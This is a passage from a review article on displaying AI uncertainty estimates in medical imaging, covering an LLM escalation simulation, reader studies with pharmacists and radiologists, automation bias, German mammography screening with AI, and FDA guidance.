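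GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, then acted as a decision-support agent. For each radiograph it received an invented request from a clinician and the classifier's results. For each finding, it had to either commit to the classifier's answer or escalate by ordering a check, such as a second reading by a radiologist, an ultrasound or a CT scan. The researchers varied two things:

- The information was either the prediction alone or the prediction with the dropout uncertainty.
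- The format was either raw numbers or a flag that marked each finding as "elevated risk" or "normal".

A small statistical model, fitted on validation images, set the flag using the same information that the agent received as raw numbers. The other instructions were the same in all four conditions.

The agent escalated 63% of the classifier's errors when it received the prediction and uncertainty as raw numbers, and 79% with the flag. A flag based on the prediction alone also helped, by 11 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the classifier should do the numerical reasoning and give the agent a finished judgement.

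A separate analysis covered the "unreliable" half of the findings, those with above-median dropout uncertainty. The agent committed to a wrong diagnosis on 8.5% of these with raw numbers and on 2.7% with the flag, when it also escalated far more of them.

| Per 100 unreliable findings | Raw numbers | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 66 | 84 |
| Committed to a right answer | 25.5 | 13.3 |
| Committed to a wrong answer | 8.5 | 2.7 |

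The flag led to 18 more escalations per 100 findings. About six of these prevented a confident misdiagnosis, and the other twelve sent correct answers for checking. If the agent had escalated 18 more findings at random from the 34 it had committed to, misdiagnoses would have fallen from 8.5 to about 4. Most of the improvement therefore comes from escalating more often, and a smaller part from choosing better which findings to escalate.

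The fall from 8.5% to 2.7% measures the effect of the format, not of dropout, because the agent had the dropout uncertainty in both conditions. With the flag, the agent performed almost exactly as well as the statistical model behind it, so a hospital could get much the same result by applying the flag without an agent.

No clinicians took part in the study. Hauke and colleagues read the agent's decisions from its structured output, and they say that 2,000 consultations were too many for clinicians to assess. They leave validation with clinicians to future work. A doctor may not follow a flag as closely as the agent did.

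Nobody carried out the checks the agent ordered either. The study counts an escalated finding as a misdiagnosis avoided, whatever the radiologist's review or the CT scan would have shown. The Utrecht data suggest this is optimistic, because two radiologists together found only about 60% of the cancers in the examinations where the system's predictions were uncertain.

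## Experiments that show uncertainty to clinicians

Doctors did not see uncertainty estimates in the workflows of the last section, and experiments that show them to clinicians are rare. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, write that most studies of dropout uncertainty test only technical performance and do not include rigorous experiments with clinicians. Developers often justify uncertainty estimates by saying they should create trust. *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* (2026) describes ensembles of evidential networks trained on 1,655 MRI scans to outline meningiomas (tumours of the brain's lining). It calls the lack of calibrated uncertainty a major barrier to clinical use because this lack limits clinicians' trust.

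Trust is easy to measure but is weak evidence of benefit, because a doctor who trusts a classifier more will follow it more often whether it is right or wrong. A good display should raise trust in right answers and lower it in wrong ones, and the best evidence of this is the number of correct decisions. Several of the experiments below measured only trust or speed. Only two of the experiments, one with pharmacists and one on spinal tuberculosis, are known to have used a variational method, Monte Carlo dropout in both cases.

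### Pharmacists checking pills

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 30 licensed pharmacists in the United States checked whether prescription bottles held the right pills. For each bottle, the pharmacist compared a photograph of the contents with a reference picture and clicked "accept" or "reject". Like image diagnosis, the task is a visual check by a professional, here with help from a dropout network. The trial measured correct decisions and speed.

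The researchers ran a 34-layer network 50 times on each photograph with dropout on, which gave 50 probabilities for the pill it had identified. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles without help and 100 with help, in random order. For 15 of them, the help was four boxes showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription. The other 15 saw the same boxes and a histogram of the 50 probabilities, in which a sharper peak meant closer agreement between the runs.

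The network normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly. To see how pharmacists respond to its errors, Lester and colleagues chose images on which it was right only 79% of the time. In three cases it misidentified the pill in a misfilled bottle but still correctly advised rejecting the bottle, so its advice was right for 82 of the 100 bottles. They also misfilled 24 of the 100 bottles, although they cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5% in practice.

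Pharmacists made the correct decision 91.3% of the time without help, 93.1% with the histogram and 94.2% with the boxes alone. Overall, they did slightly worse when shown uncertainty than when given plain advice, but the effect depended on the kind of bottle.

| Bottle and advice | Bottles per pharmacist | Correct without help | Correct with boxes | Correct with boxes and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
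| Misfilled, advice to reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Misfilled, advice to accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Correctly filled, advice to accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correctly filled, advice to reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to accept a misfilled bottle. That claim rests on the second row, where the 15 pharmacists in each group saw only two bottles each, so 83.3% against 76.7% is 25 correct decisions out of 30 against 23. If both groups had the same true rate of 80%, a gap of two or more in either direction would still appear about 60% of the time. A trial that could reliably detect a difference of this size would need about 560 such decisions in each group, or 280 pharmacists with two bottles each. Pharmacists without help caught 81.2% of misfilled bottles, so even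 if the difference is real, the histogram only returned pharmacists to about the accuracy they had without the network.

The other rows contain many more decisions. Of the 360 misfilled bottles, the histogram group caught 342 and the boxes group 326. Of the 1,140 correctly filled bottles, the histogram group wrongly rejected 86 and the boxes group 52. Compared with the boxes, the histogram seems to have made pharmacists more willing to reject a bottle, but not much better at telling good bottles from bad. Signal detection theory measures that ability separately, as d′. Calculated from the pooled rates, d′ is about 2.5 without help, 3.0 with the boxes and 3.1 with the histogram.

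Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram introduced doubt, which made pharmacists more cautious whatever the advice. The first three rows fit this explanation, but in the last row the histogram group rejected fewer bottles than the boxes group. The histogram may therefore have provided some useful information about when the advice was wrong.

Extra caution can be worthwhile, because a needless rejection leads to a second check, while a missed error may harm a patient. This depends on how common errors are. If 1.5% of bottles were misfilled and the pharmacists' rates stayed the same, pharmacists using the histogram would catch about 0.7 more misfilled bottles and needlessly reject about 29 more bottles for every 1,000 checked. These are rough estimates, because the rates would probably change with a network that is right 98% of the time.

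The histogram group was also faster than the boxes group, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds depending on the kind of bottle and advice. But with so few participants, randomization left the groups unequal. The average age was 36 in the histogram group and 43 in the boxes group, and one pharmacist in the histogram group had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the boxes group. Lester and colleagues report only a combined unaided time for the two groups, so some of the difference in speed may come from the participants rather than the display. The unaided trials also used different images from the aided ones.

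Two other papers analyse the same trial. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) asked the pharmacists to rate their trust after every bottle they checked with AI help. Trust at the end was higher with the histogram (reported p = 0.04). However, the test statistic of 1.85 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.07 in the usual two-tailed test, so the evidence is weaker than the reported value suggests.

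Trust also changed from bottle to bottle. With the histogram, it rose more after correct advice to accept a bottle and fell more after wrong advice to accept one, as it should. But it also fell after correct advice to reject a misfilled bottle, whereas in the boxes group it rose. Pharmacists were shown after each bottle whether they had been right. Most clinicians don't get such prompt feedback in practice, so they may take much longer to learn when to trust a display.

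Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked the pharmacists' eyes through their webcams. When the network's advice was on the screen, it drew 19% to 26% of their fixations, but they looked at the photograph of the bottle as often as before. Pharmacists who saw the uncertainty spent longer looking at the photograph and the reference picture, which is hard to reconcile with their faster decisions. Excluding outliers removed 109 of the 1,500 trials with the histogram and 135 of the 1,500 with the boxes from the eye-tracking analysis, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the conflict.

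### Studies that measured trust

Duan and colleagues tested dropout-based uncertainty maps with nine physicians. Their network outlines the damage from spinal tuberculosis on MRI scans. They trained five copies, ran each 30 times with 30% dropout and coloured every pixel by the entropy of the predictions. Each physician reviewed 30 scans with the network's outline, 15 of them with the coloured map laid over the image.

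With the map, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. The physicians also rated the outlines' quality higher, at 3.7 instead of 3.4. Because the map does not change an outline and the researchers balanced the scans between the two conditions, the higher rating suggests that the map made similar outlines look better.

Greater trust would be a problem if it extended to bad outlines. The researchers had chosen ten of the 30 scans because the network outlined them poorly, and a useful map would lower trust in those. They report trust by seniority but not by the quality of the outline. Trust rose most among residents, by 0.9 points, and least among the most senior physicians, by 0.4. In four of five cases where the network had clearly failed, the map highlighted the wrong region, but the study did not record whether the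 physicians noticed. Shorter reviews and greater trust could mean that the map directed attention well, or that physicians checked less carefully.

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, asked five medical experts whether they agreed with a classifier's labels for nine images of blood cells. The uncertainty score came from reconstruction error, with more weight on the parts of the image that mattered most to the prediction, and not from variational inference. Three of the labels were right and had low uncertainty, three were wrong and had high uncertainty, and three were wrong and had low uncertainty.

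The experts agreed with a wrong label in 12 of 30 responses, and Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance. But the uncertainty score was low in 15 of the 30 responses, so experts who relied on it entirely would have accepted the wrong label in those 15. The paper does not report how many of the 12 agreements had low scores, and no experts judged the images without scores. The result therefore cannot show whether the experts ignored high scores or were misled by low ones.

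The experts then saw a map of the parts of the image that contributed most to the uncertainty. Their confidence tended to rise for the right labels and fall for the wrong ones with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong labels with low uncertainty, and in four responses the map increased an expert's confidence in a wrong label. These experts said the map matched their own reasons for doubt.

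Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, warn that a doctor who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted area of an explanation map will assume that the network used that feature, although the map shows only which area influenced the network's output. Their own system explains its diagnoses in terms that dermatologists use. Compared with a system without explanations, it raised dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. The study did not test uncertainty estimates, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of displaying them, but it shows that a display can change how confident doctors feel.

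### Mammograms with certainty scores or zones

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which four radiologists judged 200 breast lesions on mammograms. All the lesions were in the category BI-RADS 4, suspicious enough for a biopsy, and biopsies had found cancer in 99. The radiologists first classified each lesion alone. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced a 50-layer neural network, followed by the network's prediction and its certainty, and could change their answer at each step. The network was not variational, and its certainty was the probability it assigned to the class it had chosen.

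The radiologists' average accuracy was 75.0% without help, 75.3% with the heatmap, and 77.8% with the heatmap, prediction and certainty together. The final gain is about six lesions per radiologist. The network's accuracy was about 73%, calculated from its sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 70%, so the radiologists improved with help from a network no better than they were. This can happen when the radiologist and the network make different mistakes and the radiologist can tell which answer to prefer.

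The certainty may have helped the radiologists, but the study cannot show this because it presented the prediction and the certainty together. All four said the certainty affected their trust, and they reported changing their minds when it reached 70% to 80% and the heatmap looked plausible. If the network was overconfident, as many are, predictions above that threshold would be wrong more often than they should be at that level of certainty.

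A study presented at the 2026 annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America found a larger effect. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the study based on an interview with one of its researchers, Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital. The AI system sorts mammograms into three zones. Positive predictions are reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and negative predictions are reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the "uncertain" zone, the system advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

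| Reading | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

The article's summary reports 93% sensitivity with zones. The negative predictive value is the share of women cleared by a reading who do not have cancer. Specificity, positive predictive value and AUC did not differ significantly. Hall does not name the method used to produce the zones or say how many radiologists and mammograms the study included.

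When unaided readers cleared a woman, they were right only 66.4% of the time. A reader who cleared women at random would be right as often as women in the set were healthy, so if the unaided readers did better than chance, more than a third of the women had cancer. In the Utrecht screening data the share was below 1%, and there almost any reader's negative answers would be right more than 99% of the time. The 28-point gain in negative predictive value therefore could not carry over to screening, although the gain in sensitivity might.

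The study was probably small. The sensitivities match 37, 44 and 57 detections out of 60, though other counts are possible. A rise of more than 20 points in sensitivity at an unchanged specificity should also raise the AUC. The AUC did not rise significantly, which suggests that the study had too few cases to measure the rise, or that specificity fell by too little for the study to detect. Bahl says that larger reader studies and validation in more varied screening populations are needed.

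### Automation bias

Bahl supports the zones by arguing that confident but wrong assessments cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement. Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham measured automation bias in a pilot study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 and summarized in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with commercial software. The software marks suspicious regions and gives each a score of up to 100, but does not estimate its own uncertainty.

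In the 14 cases where the software missed the cancer, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that their fixation rate fell only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, so they may have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them because the software had not marked them.

The set exaggerates how often this would happen, because 40 of the 60 cases had cancer and the software missed more than a third of those cancers. The readings with software also always came after the readings without it. Even so, the study points to a gap in many uncertainty displays, which attach uncertainty only to the regions the software marks and so give no warning about regions it doesn't mark. An uncertainty estimate for the whole mammogram could help, but only if it is high for the missed cancers. The one cancer lost in the Utrecht simulation had low uncertainty.

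False marks did less harm. On the 14 cases where the software wrongly marked a region, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% when they used it. In one normal mammogram, the software marked three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when they read it alone, but only two did with the software. The low scores may have reassured them, in which case an ordinary score already served as an uncertainty display.

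### How radiologists weigh a probability

A probability is the simplest way to show uncertainty, and it should let doctors rely on a classifier's confident predictions and use their own judgment otherwise. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without predictions from a network. The predictions were probabilities for each finding, produced by the ordinary network that Irvin and colleagues built for CheXpert. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, and the main analysis covered two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

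The network had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, they moved their own probabilities about 18% closer to them, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, which the network did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines gains and losses. Assistance helped the radiologists when the network gave a finding a probability below 0.2 and harmed them when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure without it and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. The radiologists had read about the network's accuracy, seen 50 examples of its output and passed a comprehension test. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

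To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how each radiologist combined two opinions:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\left[\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right] + d\,\log\frac{h}{1-h}$$

In this equation, h is the radiologist's probability without help, a is the network's probability, π is how common the finding is, and p is the radiologist's probability after seeing the network's. The term in square brackets is the evidence that the network adds to the base rate. If the two opinions were independent, the correct weights would be b = 1 and d = 1. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the network's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight for independent evidence.

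Underweighting good advice reduces its benefit but does not make anyone's diagnoses worse. The harm came from radiologists treating the network's opinion as independent of their own. Both look at the same film and often respond to the same shadow, so the network's opinion partly repeats what the radiologist already knows. In the model that best fitted their decisions, radiologists ignored this overlap.

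Suppose that 10% of patients have a finding, and that the radiologist and the network each put its probability at 0.5 for one film. If the two opinions are independent, the combined probability should be 0.90. If both come from the same shadow, the network adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.5. With the estimated weights, the radiologist reports 0.64, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

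The same arithmetic explains why an uncertain prediction can do harm. Developers may intend a probability of 0.4 to mean "don't rely on this", but for a finding that only 10% of patients have, it counts as evidence that the finding is present. A radiologist who had put the probability at 0.05 moves to about 0.11. In the experiment, radiologists reported higher probabilities when they could see network predictions between 0.2 and 0.6, although correctly combining their own estimates with the network's would have lowered them on average.

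When the network is confident, radiologists instead give its prediction too little weight. If the radiologist's own probability is 0.3 and the network gives 0.02, combining them as independent opinions would give 0.07, but the estimated weights give a revised probability of 0.23.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that ideally combining a radiologist's opinion with the network's would give an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the network alone. Because radiologists combine them badly, the researchers recommend giving most cases either to the network or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. This resembles the referral rules in the last section, but doctors who saw an uncertain prediction beside each referred case might do worse than the simulations in that section suggest.

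The errors vary among radiologists. In one part of the experiment, radiologists read the same films with and without the network, and 48% of them improved with it. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit, but radiologists who judged their own accuracy well benefited more.

### Numbers, histograms, flags and zones

These experiments used different displays, as well as different tasks and sources of uncertainty.

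| Display | Study | Source of the uncertainty | Outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for each finding | Agarwal and colleagues | Ordinary network | Correct decisions, speed |
| Certainty with prediction and heatmap | Jungmann and colleagues | Ordinary network | Correct decisions |
| Uncertainty score, then map | Wang and colleagues | Reconstruction error | Agreement, confidence |
| Histogram of 50 runs | Lester and colleagues | Monte Carlo dropout | Correct decisions, speed |
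| Coloured map | Duan and colleagues | Monte Carlo dropout in five networks | Trust, speed |
| Three zones | Hall | Not stated | Correct decisions |

None of these experiments compares several formats on the same cases with the same clinicians, so differences between their results may come from the tasks. We can only ask what clinicians still have to work out for themselves with each format.

Readers who are given a number still have to weigh the evidence themselves, and Agarwal and colleagues found errors in that step. A histogram requires more interpretation. The pharmacists had to judge where the 50 probabilities lay and how widely they spread, in a check that took about five to ten seconds. Lester and colleagues call for displays that are easier to interpret, and they cite a review of 24 studies of safety-critical work in which users preferred clean and simple displays.

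With a flag or a zone, clinicians don't have to decide how much weight to give an uncertainty value. In the simulation in the last section, a language model that received a flag escalated more of the classifier's errors than one that received raw numbers, but no clinician took part. The "uncertain" zone in the mammography study is also an instruction to radiologists to rely on their own judgment. This is close to what Agarwal and colleagues recommend, provided that the display also hides the prediction in that zone.

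Somebody must choose the thresholds between zones and check them again at each new hospital. Zones also encourage radiologists to rely more on the model's answers outside the uncertain zone. If a cancer lands in the "rule-out" zone, the radiologist is told that the negative answer is reliable, and the Nottingham results suggest that readers readily follow such cues. A study of zones should therefore report separately how many cancers radiologists miss in that zone.

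The timing of the display may matter as much as its form. Jungmann and colleagues asked for an opinion before showing any help, whereas the pharmacists saw the advice from the start. Lester and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which veterinary radiologists agreed less with a machine's advice when it came after their own first decision, whether or not the advice was right. Asking for an opinion first could therefore protect clinicians from bad advice but also lead them to reject good advice.

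*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of formats. It tested five ways of describing an AI system's performance in a controlled study of 272 participants, though its summary does not identify them as clinicians. Stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve participants' decisions. Showing how the system had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one did help, especially when the system was wrong but confident.

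An uncertainty estimate does not flag mistakes that the model makes confidently, but a record of similar past cases could help catch some of them. This would need a store of cases with known outcomes and a way to find similar ones, such as comparing the latent codes described earlier.

The participants in that comparison made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better, which is a reason not to choose a display by asking clinicians which one they like. Lester and colleagues added their histogram because pharmacists who helped design the software had asked to see the probability of each prediction. In the trial, the pharmacists who saw the histogram made slightly fewer correct decisions than those who saw only the boxes.

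## Evidence from clinical practice and regulation

Breast screening in Germany is the closest that routine care comes to the referral rules and displays described in the last two sections. A commercial system used there gives results only for examinations on which its confidence is high, but it does not use a variational estimate of uncertainty.

### Confidence-based screening in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman. The AI system, Vara MG, is certified as a medical device in Europe, and the company that makes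 it employs some of the researchers.

The system has two functions:

- *Normal triaging* marks examinations with very low scores as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist.
- The *safety net* covers examinations with very high scores. It stays hidden until the radiologist has judged the examination unsuspicious. Then an alert appears with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist can accept or reject it.

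During the study, the system tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, and 1.5% had scores high enough for the safety net. It left the other 42% unclassified.

Convolutional networks score each image, and another model combines these scores, along with those of any earlier mammograms, into a number between 0 and 1. Eisemann and colleagues call this number a confidence estimate. It resembles the softmax confidence of an ordinary network, and they describe no random weights, sampled codes or repeated runs. A mammogram unlike any in the training data could still score near 0 and be tagged "normal". The study tested whether software should comment only on clear cases, but it did not compare this score with any other measure of uncertainty, so it gives no evidence on whether variational inference would pick those cases better.

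Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software or their usual software. The AI group consists of the 260,739 examinations for which at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software. This choice distorted the comparison because some radiologists read the "normal" examinations with the AI software and then switched back for the rest. The researchers corrected for this by weighting the examinations according to who read them and what the AI had predicted.

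| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The corrected detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The correction more than doubled the gap in detection and reversed the gap in recalls, so the conclusions depend heavily on it. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, the apparent effect was only 0.8%, which supports the correction.

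About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were early cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have caused harm. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to learn whether the extra detections prevent later cancers.

The study also gives some idea of how often the system was confident and wrong. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations with a "normal" tag, or about one in 5,800. Only 20 of these cancers were in the AI group, compared with about 27 if the detection rate had been the same in both groups. The difference may be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their software. Automation bias is another possibility, though the AI group recalled slightly more of the women with this tag (12.3 per 1,000, against 10.8). Nobody yet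 knows how many cancers both the software and the radiologists missed.

In the study, radiologists read every examination, including those the system classified as normal. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" ones, the number of examinations to read would have fallen by 56.7%, and the AI group would still have had a detection rate 16.7% higher than the control group, with 15% fewer recalls. Like the Utrecht simulation, this is a calculation from past readings, not a test in practice.

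### Interviews with physicians and patients

Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians in Belgium, five of them radiologists, for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. Seven of the 11 had used AI in their practice. One radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Physicians worried that this creates an impression of certainty in cases where they would consider several possibilities.

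The complaint applies to any classifier that must choose from a fixed list, but not to every product. Vara MG leaves about two in five examinations unclassified, using an ordinary score and two thresholds.

However, these physicians may not be satisfied with a system that abstains when it is unsure. They thought AI would be most valuable in the "gray zones" of diagnosis, where they also trusted its output least. Abstaining would avoid misleading them there, but it would give them no help with the cases they find hardest. In the Utrecht data, the examinations that the system was unsure about were also harder for radiologists.

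Another radiologist expected the software to detect every cancer but also highlight much that is not cancer. Physicians feared these false positives would lead to unnecessary tests and could damage trust if patients saw the results without an explanation.

The researchers also surveyed 51 patients with prostate cancer, of whom 23 wanted AI tools in their own diagnosis, 23 were uncertain and five did not want them. Among the 28 who were uncertain or unwilling, 52% were highly concerned about losing human connection and 48% about who would be accountable for errors. Most of those worried about an inaccurate diagnosis rated that concern as moderate. Better uncertainty estimates would therefore not address these patients' main concerns.

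The interviews involved 11 volunteers from one country, so they cannot show how common these views are. They suggest that some physicians want software to indicate when it is uncertain, but do not show whether those physicians would prefer a number, a map or a flag. Fan argues that clinicians may find a single confidence number unclear and hard to relate to their decisions, and that patients need a different explanation from the one doctors get. This is an opinion, and the experiments in the last section did not establish which format works best.

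### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), advises developers of devices that use AI. The guidance will not be binding even in its final form, and "should" in FDA guidance means that the agency recommends something but does not require it. Developers must still follow the existing laws and regulations that the draft refers to.

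| Subject | Legal duty | Recommendation in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Enable the intended user to use the device safely | Explain what the output means, how well the device performs and its known limitations |
| Public summary | Give enough detail to show the basis for the FDA's decision, for most devices | Describe the statistical confidence and uncertainty of predictions, where applicable |
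| Thresholds and calibration | No specific duty cited | Explain how the developer set any thresholds and calibrated the output |
| After sale | Report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Plan how to detect changes in images, patients, disease prevalence and users' behaviour |

None of these recommendations calls for developers to show doctors how uncertain the device's output is for each patient. The FDA wants information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs mainly so that its own reviewers can interpret those outputs. It suggests studies of repeatability and reproducibility, which measure how much the output changes when someone repeats the test.

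Repeatability and predictive uncertainty are different properties. An ordinary classifier gives an ambiguous film the same probability of 0.5 every time, while a variational network's output varies with the weights it draws. If the probabilities from 30 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average will typically vary by about 0.04 between readings. A developer could prevent this by using the same random draws every time.

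For devices that help doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which doctors work with and without the device. Such a study could show that a device with an uncertainty display helps doctors, but not that the display is the reason. Showing that would require a third condition with the same device but no display, like the one in the pharmacist trial. The FDA also warns that poorly designed explanation tools and visualisations could significantly mislead users, and recommends testing them. The same risk applies to the coloured uncertainty maps that physicians saw in the spinal tuberculosis experiment.

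The draft dates from January 2025, and the FDA placed the final version on a lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's centre for medical devices, said the centre planned to issue the final version. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is now among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

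The European Union's AI Act also has articles on transparency and human oversight. Unlike the FDA's draft, the Act is a law, so these articles legally bind developers once they apply to a product.

PRAIM covers only one product, Vara MG, so it cannot show whether other authorised products report uncertainty for each case or use variational inference. Finding out would require a product-by-product search of the American and European device registers, and the public summaries might not include enough detail. The FDA recommends that these summaries state the class of model, such as a convolutional neural network, but that class includes networks with either random or fixed weights. A reader would also need the description of how the device calculates confidence.

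### Obstacles in daily use

Fan notes that repeated runs take time, and Bayesian networks often need training from scratch. The run time matters little for a single small image, but a German screening examination has four mammograms. Thirty runs per image would mean 120 passes through the network, plus more for any earlier images, unless only the last layer were variational.

A developer who adds random layers to a product already on the market has to determine whether the change requires a new submission to the FDA. The FDA lets developers describe planned changes in advance and, once it has authorised the plan, make them without another submission. A company could use such a plan to add variational layers or adjust a threshold, if the FDA accepted it.

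Developers need to keep checking thresholds throughout a product's life. Vara's developers chose theirs using past German data, aiming to tag 60% of examinations as normal. The actual share was close, at 56.7%, but an average over 12 sites can hide differences between them. The company also updated its AI models three times during the study. With a variational network, it would have to recheck the uncertainty threshold after each update.

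If a hospital can set its own threshold, the FDA recommends that the developer explain who may change it and how users can tell which setting is active. Otherwise, a doctor who moves between two hospitals might not know that the same flag stands for a different level of uncertainty at each.

A device's performance can also drift after installation as patients, scanners or disease patterns change. The FDA warns that users may not notice this if the device is highly automated. Uncertainty estimates make drift easier to check for because they don't require confirmed diagnoses. If a system usually classifies 60% of examinations as normal and the share falls to 45%, someone should investigate. But a stable share doesn't prove that performance has held steady, since networks can assign high confidence to predictions on unfamiliar images.

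Alerts also create extra work. In the AI group, the safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts, or about nine per 1,000 examinations. They accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts had also flagged cancers.

The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 30 seconds for those without a tag or alert. That suggests roughly ten extra minutes per 1,000 examinations, which is little time for the cancers found. Alerts for every uncertain case would be much more disruptive. The Utrecht system classified 61.9% of examinations as uncertain, and radiologists would probably find such frequent alerts easy to ignore. Vara's system avoids this problem by showing no tag or alert for examinations in the middle range.

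Even so, some radiologists did not use the AI software for those examinations. It lacked a synchronised zoom for enlarging all four images at once until the company added one during the study. Marks made in one program also did not display properly in another, which made it harder to discuss suspicious cases with colleagues. These radiologists would not have seen an uncertainty display in the same software for many of the examinations that needed the most thought.
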